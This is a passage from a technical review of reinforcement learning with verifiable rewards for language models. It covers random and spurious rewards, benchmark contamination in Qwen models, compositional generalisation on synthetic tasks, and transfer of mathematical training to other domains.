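To separate the two, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The model can't have memorised these. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on problems with 5 and 10 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never have been earned. They gave partial credit instead:

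reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,585, the error is 1 and the relative error is almost zero, so the reward is about 0.5. Correct rewards of this kind steadily improved performance, and the trained model eventually beat the best of 16 responses from the untrained one. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps that largely disappeared at 10. Rewarding the opposite of correctness quickly ruined performance.

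Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment shows that random rewards can't generally replace correct ones, but it doesn't establish that contamination caused the gains. RandomCalculation is both new and much harder for Qwen than MATH-500, so random rewards might fail there because the model has no reliable method to strengthen.

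Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen assigned increasing probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but decreasing probability to the full text, including the question. Llama and OLMo assigned decreasing probability to both. The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18–20. Strengthening or weakening particular units there raised or lowered the score on contaminated problems.

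These tests show that the layers affect the gains, but they don't show that the layers carry only memorized material. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question the model solved by switching to code would also count. They chose Minerva as a contaminated benchmark because its scores changed so much, yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete only 0.37% of Minerva's questions when given the first 60% of each. Either that test misses some kinds of memorization or large gains don't require it. On LiveMathBench, the model made small gains on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute these gains to formatting and abilities the model already had.

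Some of the apparent gain also comes from how researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the standard chat format sharply lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 only brought it up to what it could already score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat its own starting model when the starting model gets an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples.

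### Starting strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. In one run with random rewards and no clipping, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't make similar gains. On harder training problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while the distilled Llama and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved early in training.

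So contamination doesn't guarantee a gain, and models outside the Qwen family can improve too. But memorization could still explain the distilled Llama's gain, since both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Chen and colleagues' theory explains less than the experiments suggest. Suppose a model gets n of 16 responses right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give the right responses a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16. This is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards remove all of this advantage on average. A strong model loses less because its advantage under correct rewards was smaller, but its right responses still end up with an average advantage of zero, like any other model's. A weak model with only 2 right responses also loses 1.75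 on average. Chen and colleagues add that more of a strong model's loss comes from right answers that go unrewarded, and less from wrong answers that are rewarded. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

Random rewards can also harm a model that already answers most questions correctly. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Training with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts damaged mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

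Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems reproduced the gains Shao and colleagues found, but training it on 10,000 everyday chat prompts barely improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. Clay and colleagues think that a narrow set of prompts concentrates the model on what it already does on such prompts, while a broad set spreads random changes across everything it does. Their two sets differ in both size and variety, so it isn't clear which matters more.

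### Identical rewards, different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what the model itself contributes. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly after it moved on to more carefully selected, task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards. They were tested on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, which rules out memorised questions. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

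| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, so the quality of the responses can't be the only explanation. But the gains behind these averages varied widely between runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The last row is stronger evidence because at least six runs must have improved to produce that average.

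In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to learn from, so the instruction seems to have prompted a way of responding that rewards received by chance could strengthen.

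Mao and colleagues suggest using random rewards to probe a model's dormant ability, meaning what it could do with a little more training. Early OLMo 2 checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved a lot with correct rewards but little with random ones, and some of the latest improved with both. Across 12 late checkpoints, however, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three. Identifying the run that worked requires an answer key, so the best score overstates what a model can achieve without one. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to express existing abilities more reliably.

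No single explanation fits all of these results. Training might strengthen a model's habits, its memorised answers, or both. Clipping could cause this, and so could luck when a study has only a few runs. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Learning from few or unreliable answers

Random rewards are an extreme case of weak supervision, in which correct answers are scarce, unreliable or missing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come close to its maximum training reward. By then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 and 10.5 on a set of hard science questions. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct reached that point in 55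 steps but gained 10.8 and 3.9 points on the same tests.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama did worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rarer in pre-training text. Rewarding majority answers gave lasting gains only in the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers eventually ruined performance in every case.

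Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain Llama's failure. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's mathematical reasoning was much less likely to support its answer, even when the answer was right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers to the training problems.

To try to fix this before reinforcement learning, they trained a base Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems. One version learned from full chains of thought and another from final solutions to the same problems. Only the version trained on full chains of thought improved substantially when reinforcement learning used eight problems or rewarded majority answers. It also improved the most when 70% of the answers were wrong. Skipping the extra mathematical text made the gains smaller.

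This is better evidence than a comparison between different companies' models, because both versions started from the same Llama model. It shows that worked reasoning in earlier training can determine whether a weak reward helps, though the chains of thought also contained about four times as much text as the solutions alone.

### Controls for a claim about a reward

Anyone who claims that a reward taught a model something should repeat the training with random rewards, keeping the problems, prompts and number of steps the same. Rahman and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, which they interpret as transfer to another subject. But random rewards had raised the same model's score by 21.4 points, so the gain may have had nothing to do with graphs. Training with the original rewards and with random rewards should each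 be run several times, given how much the results of Mao and colleagues varied.

Even a lead over random rewards doesn't show how much the answer key contributed. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, adds a comparison with rewards for majority answers and divides the total gain into three parts:

total gain = (random − untrained) + (majority − random) + (correct − majority)

Gao calls the middle part elicitation because a majority reward makes the model more consistent without providing information about which answers are right. Only the last part needs an answer key. In Gao's simulation, a strong model gained 11.6 points from elicitation and 0.7 from the answer key. A weak model lost 5.3 points from elicitation, because its most common answers were usually wrong, and gained 34.8 from the answer key.

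Random rewards do almost nothing in that simulation, so it doesn't reproduce the effect on Qwen. Applying the formula to the results of Shao and colleagues gives 21.4 points for random rewards, 5.7 for elicitation and 2.0 for the answer key. But correct rewards may have taught the model more than 2 points suggests. When Qwen was trained with correct rewards, its use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which didn't happen with random rewards. Two models can therefore score similarly on a contaminated benchmark after learning different things.

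The claim should also hold in several model families, since a habit that helps Qwen may harm Llama. The research relies heavily on Qwen, and the limited evidence from other families is a serious gap.

Finally, the test problems should be newer than the model and its training data, including the reinforcement learning data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data for OLMo 3 Instruct contained exact copies of at least 70% of the larger puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical reasoning. The model's score on that test rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Newly generated problems avoid this overlap, but the model should be able to solve some of them before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, as with RandomCalculation, a random reward could fail because the problems are too hard rather than because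 they are new.

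## Do trained models solve harder problems and new combinations of skills?

Models often solve problems somewhat harder than those they were trained on, but the gains shrink as the problems get harder. A model that has learned two skills separately often can't combine them, and training on problems that require both usually helps much more than more training on each skill alone. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, which let researchers control exactly how the test differs from the training.

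### Finding an input that gives a stated output

Pang and Wang gave a model an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find several different inputs that produce that output. One function computes the difference between each digit and the next, with the last digit compared to the first. For the output 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work.

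A model can solve this by derivation, writing |a − b| = 2, choosing one digit and calculating the other. It can also enumerate, guessing whole strings and running each through the function. Guessing works well here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct, but there are ten billion ten-digit strings.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and tested it on six others. In all of them, several inputs can give the same output. On problems the same size as those in training, with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find, the model was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It had apparently learned the better method, and it could apply that method to functions that weren't in its training.

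One harder test required three to six inputs, another used outputs of up to ten digits, and a third did both. A fourth used functions that make the string one digit longer or shorter, which none of the training functions did. Requiring more inputs did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, the share of derivation fell below 50%, and accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the model looped, trying strings until it ran out of tokens.

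This failure differs from the shortcuts described earlier because the model used a sound method in training. It seems to have learned the method without learning to rely on it when a problem looks unfamiliar. Pang and Wang found some support for this. Before the model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity which strategy it would use, and did so better than the function and test set alone would allow.

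### Why one-to-one functions helped

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with one-to-one functions, for which every output has exactly one input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. For the output 4321, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 3210, and reversing that gives 0123. No other input works, so a random four-digit guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

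They repeated the comparison three times. On the functions that change the length, the averages were:

| Training problems | Responses using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one functions only | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half many-to-one, half one-to-one | 93.3% | 21.7% |

They explain this by their theory that outcome rewards favour steps that rule out many candidates. When only one answer is correct, guessing almost never earns the reward, so deriving the answer has a larger advantage. Two other changes that make guessing less rewarding also led to more derivation: a shorter maximum response length and a ban on certain digits in the answer.

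Pang and Wang find the result surprising for three reasons. The added problems ask for one answer, so they resemble the tests less than the original problems do. They also aren't clearly harder and barely changed accuracy on familiar problems. Adding extra many-to-one functions instead didn't help, so greater variety can't explain the gain. The result is less surprising if difficulty depends on the method, as Pang and Wang point out, since one-to-one functions are easy to derive but very hard to guess.

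More frequent derivation explains only part of the improvement. In the main run, the first model used derivation in 48% of responses and scored 6.0%, so at most 12.5% of its derivations were correct. At that rate, using derivation in 91.6% of responses, as the second model did, would yield at most about 11.5%. The second model scored 25.2%, so it must also have become better at derivation or started using it on problems where it works better, though it still failed on about three-quarters of the task.

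Training with three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem led to even more derivation but lower accuracy. The model made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers, probably because it had less practice finding several answers.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 35.1%, the first trained model 35.9% and the second 39.8%. This suggests that a preference for derivation may carry over to ordinary mathematics, but two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Pang and Wang also didn't compare these gains with the effect of random rewards, which can be large in Qwen models.

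### Separate skills in OMEGA

The same base model improved unevenly on OMEGA, Sun and colleagues' mathematics benchmark. They trained the model with GRPO on the two lowest difficulty levels, 1,000 problems at a time, and tested it at a higher level. Its score on logic puzzles rose by 61 points at the training levels and 53 points at the higher level. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

Larger steps in difficulty were harder still. Training on the two lowest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training included levels 1 to 4.

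Sun and colleagues tested seven pairs of skills. Training on each skill separately raised the model's scores on those skills a lot, but for almost every pair it brought little progress on problems that combined the two. Sun and colleagues chose combined problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill and then the other. Finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, for instance, requires adapting a method for whole numbers.

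Problems that needed a new strategy were the hardest. Accuracy stayed near zero after training in most cases, and training lowered it on a matrix problem where the untrained model had done unusually well.

### Rewarding combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that models trained on separate skills fail to combine them because nothing in training rewards combining them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first learned what each function does by imitating correct worked solutions. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model with GRPO, basing the reward only on the final string.

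Suppose func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles its first letter. To work out func_16(func_15(cat)), the model must remember both functions, turn "cat" into "tac" and then turn that into "ttac".

One copy of the model practised single functions and another practised pairs. Both were then tested on functions that neither had practised in this stage:

| Functions in the test problem | Trained on single functions | Trained on pairs |
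|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | about 30% |
| 4 | near 0% | about 15% |

The first copy applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If errors on individual functions had been its only problem, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. It did far worse, so it evidently had trouble combining functions. The second copy learned something general about combining them, although its accuracy also fell faster than it would have if errors were independent. Its 64% success rate on pairs implies 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on triples, but it solved fewer than that.

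Both reinforcement learning and the choice of problems mattered. A model trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on triples.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on string pairs solved 35% of Countdown problems with three levels of composition, without having practised any combined Countdown problems. It first had to learn the individual Countdown skills, which suggests that it transferred the ability to combine skills.

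*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result in a model whose pre-training data was fully known. The model had learned only chains of simple symbol replacements. After training with a final-answer reward, it solved new problems that it had rarely solved before that training, even when given many more tries.

### Composed examples before reinforcement learning

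Rewarding combinations of skills isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic on 11 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model trained first on worked solutions and then with GRPO.

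To test composition, they chained several such problems so that later parts used earlier answers. One version of the model had seen worked solutions to two-part chains, and the other had seen only unchained problems. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had learned the individual skills.

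Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without worked examples of combinations in its first stage of training. The results may differ because Yuan's model was about five times as large, or because its reinforcement learning began with pairs, some of which it could probably already solve. A model that starts on chains of three to five parts may produce almost no sound solutions for the reward to reinforce.

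Lucky guesses may have made this worse. With only 11 possible answers, a blind guess is right 9% of the time, so about half of groups of eight guesses contain at least one right answer. A model that couldn't solve the chains would have earned rewards mostly by luck. The right output string is much harder to guess. Neither paper tests these explanations.

The same study shows how earlier training limits the choice of strategy. Some versions of the model had learned only to work forwards through the operations, some only to work backwards, and some to do either. Their accuracy on problems with six to nine operations was:

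| Worked solutions seen earlier | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem. The others never learned the method they lacked. They improved at a method they already had only when they practiced on problems harder than the worked examples. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that training works best just beyond the range of pre-training.

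*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs. A handful of worked examples could teach composition, provided that no shortcut could replace the full combination. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations, which also conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

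### From composed tasks back to single skills

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. A single-operation problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Other problems used more complex data structures.

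Models trained on composed problems did about as well on single operations as models trained only on single operations. The single-operation models improved little on composed problems, and hardly at all when the problems mixed insertions with deletions. Qwen, OLMo and Llama models all showed this asymmetry.

The gap between composed training and single-step training was largest on tasks where the model had to keep results from separate branches and merge them later. As these tasks grew longer, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero. Composed training did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the individual steps, so a lack of practice on them can't explain the difference.

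He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a composed problem:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-step training problems. C measures how well those problems cover the situations that come up in the composed task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a composed problem divided by its share of the single-step training problems. C is the largest of these ratios.

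With perfect coverage, C equals the number of steps, so a model that gets 1% of single steps wrong fails at most 30% of 30-step problems. But if one situation comes up in every composed problem and in only one of every 1,000 training problems, C is at least 1,000. At the same 1% error rate, the bound on failures is then above 100% and guarantees nothing.

In the other direction, the first step of a composed problem is itself a single-skill problem. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 10% of composed problems gets the first step wrong at most 10% of the time. These bounds show why good performance carries over more safely from composed problems to single-skill problems than the reverse, but they don't prove that training on single skills must fail.

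Composed training improved performance only modestly on tasks that needed skills it did not cover, such as turning a story about medical appointments into a formal problem.

### Which combinations models learn first

Combinations of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on larger ones. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. With 32 tries per puzzle, the smallest model solved 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number ones.

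To test new combinations of operations separately from longer puzzles, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C. The model still learned to use this pattern during training, first in puzzles with three numbers and then in larger ones. The untrained model could already write such expressions but rarely did so for the right puzzles, so training seems to have taught it when to use them.

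Among puzzles with four numbers, the models were best at solutions that split into two equal parts. The table covers solutions whose last operation is a division and gives the share of the model's attempts with each shape that were right:

| Shape of the solution | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 91% |
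| Three numbers, then one | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 83% |
| One number, then three | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues suggest that the last shape is hard because the model writes from left to right, so it must write that A is divided by something before it has computed the divisor. Larger models had less trouble with this, and for subtraction the largest model did slightly better on the last shape than on the one before it. Models trained to imitate solutions learned the shapes in a different order, so the order seems to depend on reinforcement learning as well as on the puzzle.

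### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in which problems earned a reward, what the model had seen beforehand and how far the test was from the training. The main results on combining skills line up as follows:

| Study | Problems that earned a reward | Worked combinations added beforehand | Success on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Separate skills | No | Little |
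| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | No | Little |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | No | Yes, falling with depth |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of 3–5 parts | No | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of 3–5 parts | Yes, two-part chains | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | No | Little |
| He and colleagues | Sequences of operations | No | Yes, falling with length |
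| Park and colleagues | Puzzles with 3–4 numbers | No | Yes, depending on shape |

Two studies give direct evidence that the choice of rewarded problems matters. Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues each kept the starting model the same and changed whether it practised single skills or combinations, and both found a large difference. The Countdown result fits this pattern, because even a puzzle with three numbers requires two operations. The choice of rewarded problems may also explain the failure on OMEGA, but this is still a conjecture. Yuan and colleagues tested functions applied one after another, and rewarding combinations might help less when the skills have to merge into a new method.

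Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the effect of earlier examples by changing only the worked solutions. They found that such examples can be necessary, though Yuan's result shows that they aren't always. A reasonable explanation is that the model must already succeed occasionally by sound reasoning, which worked examples, a larger model or easier first problems could make possible. Researchers could test this by taking the model that failed on chains of three to five parts and training it on two-part chains first.

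Several studies kept the model fixed and varied the distance between training and test problems. Performance usually fell as the distance grew. These distances have no common scale, so nobody can say whether adding a third string function is a bigger step than adding a fifth number in Countdown. Similarity to the test is also a poor predictor of which training problems will help. Pang and Wang's one-to-one functions were less like the test than the problems they replaced, but they made the useful method more worthwhile.

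### Larger models and less artificial tasks

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and some of the failures may disappear in stronger models. Pang and Wang chose a model that could learn their task but could still fail at it. They left two others out of the main study because Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27.1% on the familiar problems, while the newer Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. The collapse into guessing that they found is a real failure in one model, but they haven't shown that it happens in models for which the task is easy.

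*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing training problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Compared with training on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. He et al. also found their asymmetry in a small test of tool use, where the model had to turn a user's request into one or several function calls.

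Artificial tasks are also limited because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a skill and make sure the model has learned it. In a real proof or program, it is often unclear which skills are needed or where one ends and the next begins. Park and colleagues looked for their pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checked proofs. Proofs that left most of the work until the second of two parts made up 35% of the model's supervised training examples, but 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This fits the Countdown results, but Park and colleagues had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so the shift may have begun earlier.

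## Does reasoning learned on mathematics and code carry over to other subjects and to unsolved problems?

Most published work on RLVR trains models on mathematics and programming. The gains would matter far more if they carried over to science, logic and everyday work. In controlled experiments with small models, training on mathematics helps in some subjects and does little in others, and part of the apparent benefit comes from learning to give an answer in the expected form. Much larger models have now solved famous open problems, which they can't have done by recalling a known answer, but their developers have published little about the rewards used to train them.

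### Rewards compared with worked solutions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions. Because these models also differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues isolated the training method by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a reward for the right answer. They trained two others to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, one on solutions written with that model's "thinking" mode on and the other on solutions written with it off.

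The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exam questions) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The average scores were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
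| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Huan and colleagues also defined a transferability index. They calculate the relative gain on each test, which is (new score − old score) / old score, and average it within each group of tests. Then

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

If a model has improved in mathematics, an index of 50 means its other scores rose half as much, proportionally, and a negative index means they fell.

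The index uses relative gains, so one test with a low starting score can dominate it. The copy trained with reinforcement learning rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test, ACPBench, a gain of 511%. On the medical questions it rose from 37.6% to 40.2%, a gain of 7%. Applying the formula to the published scores for other reasoning gives about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation with thinking on. Without ACPBench, these fall to about 15 and zero. The copy that imitated solutions with thinking off has the highest index, 741.5, because its mathematics improved so little that the formula divides by a very small number.

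The raw scores are a better guide. Reinforcement learning raised the average in all three groups, while both kinds of imitation lowered it on tasks that need little reasoning. Some of that drop may come from badly formatted answers, since the two copies trained by imitation scored 2.3% and 3.3%, far below chance, on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up information. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did. That makes sense, because reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own responses.

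### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

Transfer works much better in some directions than in others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems were of the knights-and-knaves kind, where some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The puzzles came from a generator with 36 types of task. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points:

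| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised the logic score by 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic.

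*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* reports the same asymmetry for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. Training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, programming and science. Results in logic, predicting what a program does and answering questions about tables mostly improved only with training on the same subject. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other subjects raised scores much more on easier tests than on harder ones. Among finished 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on all six subjects scored 39.4% on Zebra Puzzle, while three models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less.

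Both studies suggest that pre-training explains the asymmetry. Qwen models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning may elicit skills they already have. To solve knights-and-knaves problems reliably, a model has to assume that one speaker is truthful, follow the consequences and backtrack when it reaches a contradiction. Its pre-training probably included much less of this kind of reasoning, and rewarding correct mathematics does little to encourage it. The explanation fits the finding by Shao and colleagues that even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score. But neither study varied the pre-training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from other causes.

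Much of the apparent transfer to mathematics and science in Yang's study was probably the model learning to finish its responses and present its answers properly, though the jump to 97.7% on logic after training on logic is too large to explain this way. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, yet the untrained model scored only about 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same untrained model at 43.4% on GPQA and 71.6% on MATH-500, where Yang and colleagues recorded about 40%.

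Yang and colleagues also found that the order of subjects mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science finished at 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. In the reverse order, it finished at 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, back to about the level of guessing. The science problems were multiple choice, so the later mathematics training may have weakened the model's habit of answering with a letter as well as any skill in science.

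### Generated tasks and larger models

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of generated tasks and tested it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
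| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Mathematics scores again rose after training on other subjects, but game scores did not. In the third row, training on games raised the model's algebra score by 22 points, which is odd because its reward for games soon stopped improving. The algebra gain therefore can't have come from much skill at games. It may have come from a general habit, such as working through a problem in steps, or just from learning the answer format, which earned a small separate reward. A run with random rewards would help to distinguish these two explanations from anything specific to games.

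Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on MATH. Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama 3.2 3B's only from 45.1% to 46.2%. As with random rewards, a large gain in Qwen may not appear in other model families.

Larger models don't necessarily transfer more of what they learn in mathematics to other subjects. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME. Their scores in programming and science hardly changed at any size, and some of the larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at Zebra Puzzle, a logic test.

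The programming result conflicts with that of Yin and colleagues. In their study, training on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 32.9% to 87.2%. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming before training, so its low starting score probably reflects how it presented its code. Tan and colleagues used an older generation of Qwen and a prompt that spelled out what a complete program should contain, which may have left less for training to fix.

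### Checkable problems and open-ended conversation

Most conversation has no correct answer to check against, so developers usually train for it with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's preferences to score whole responses. Comparing this with RLVR is difficult because the prompts and the reward normally change together. Yin and colleagues separated them by training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts of each kind with the same algorithm. They could use either reward on mathematics problems, and the reward model was never given the correct answers.

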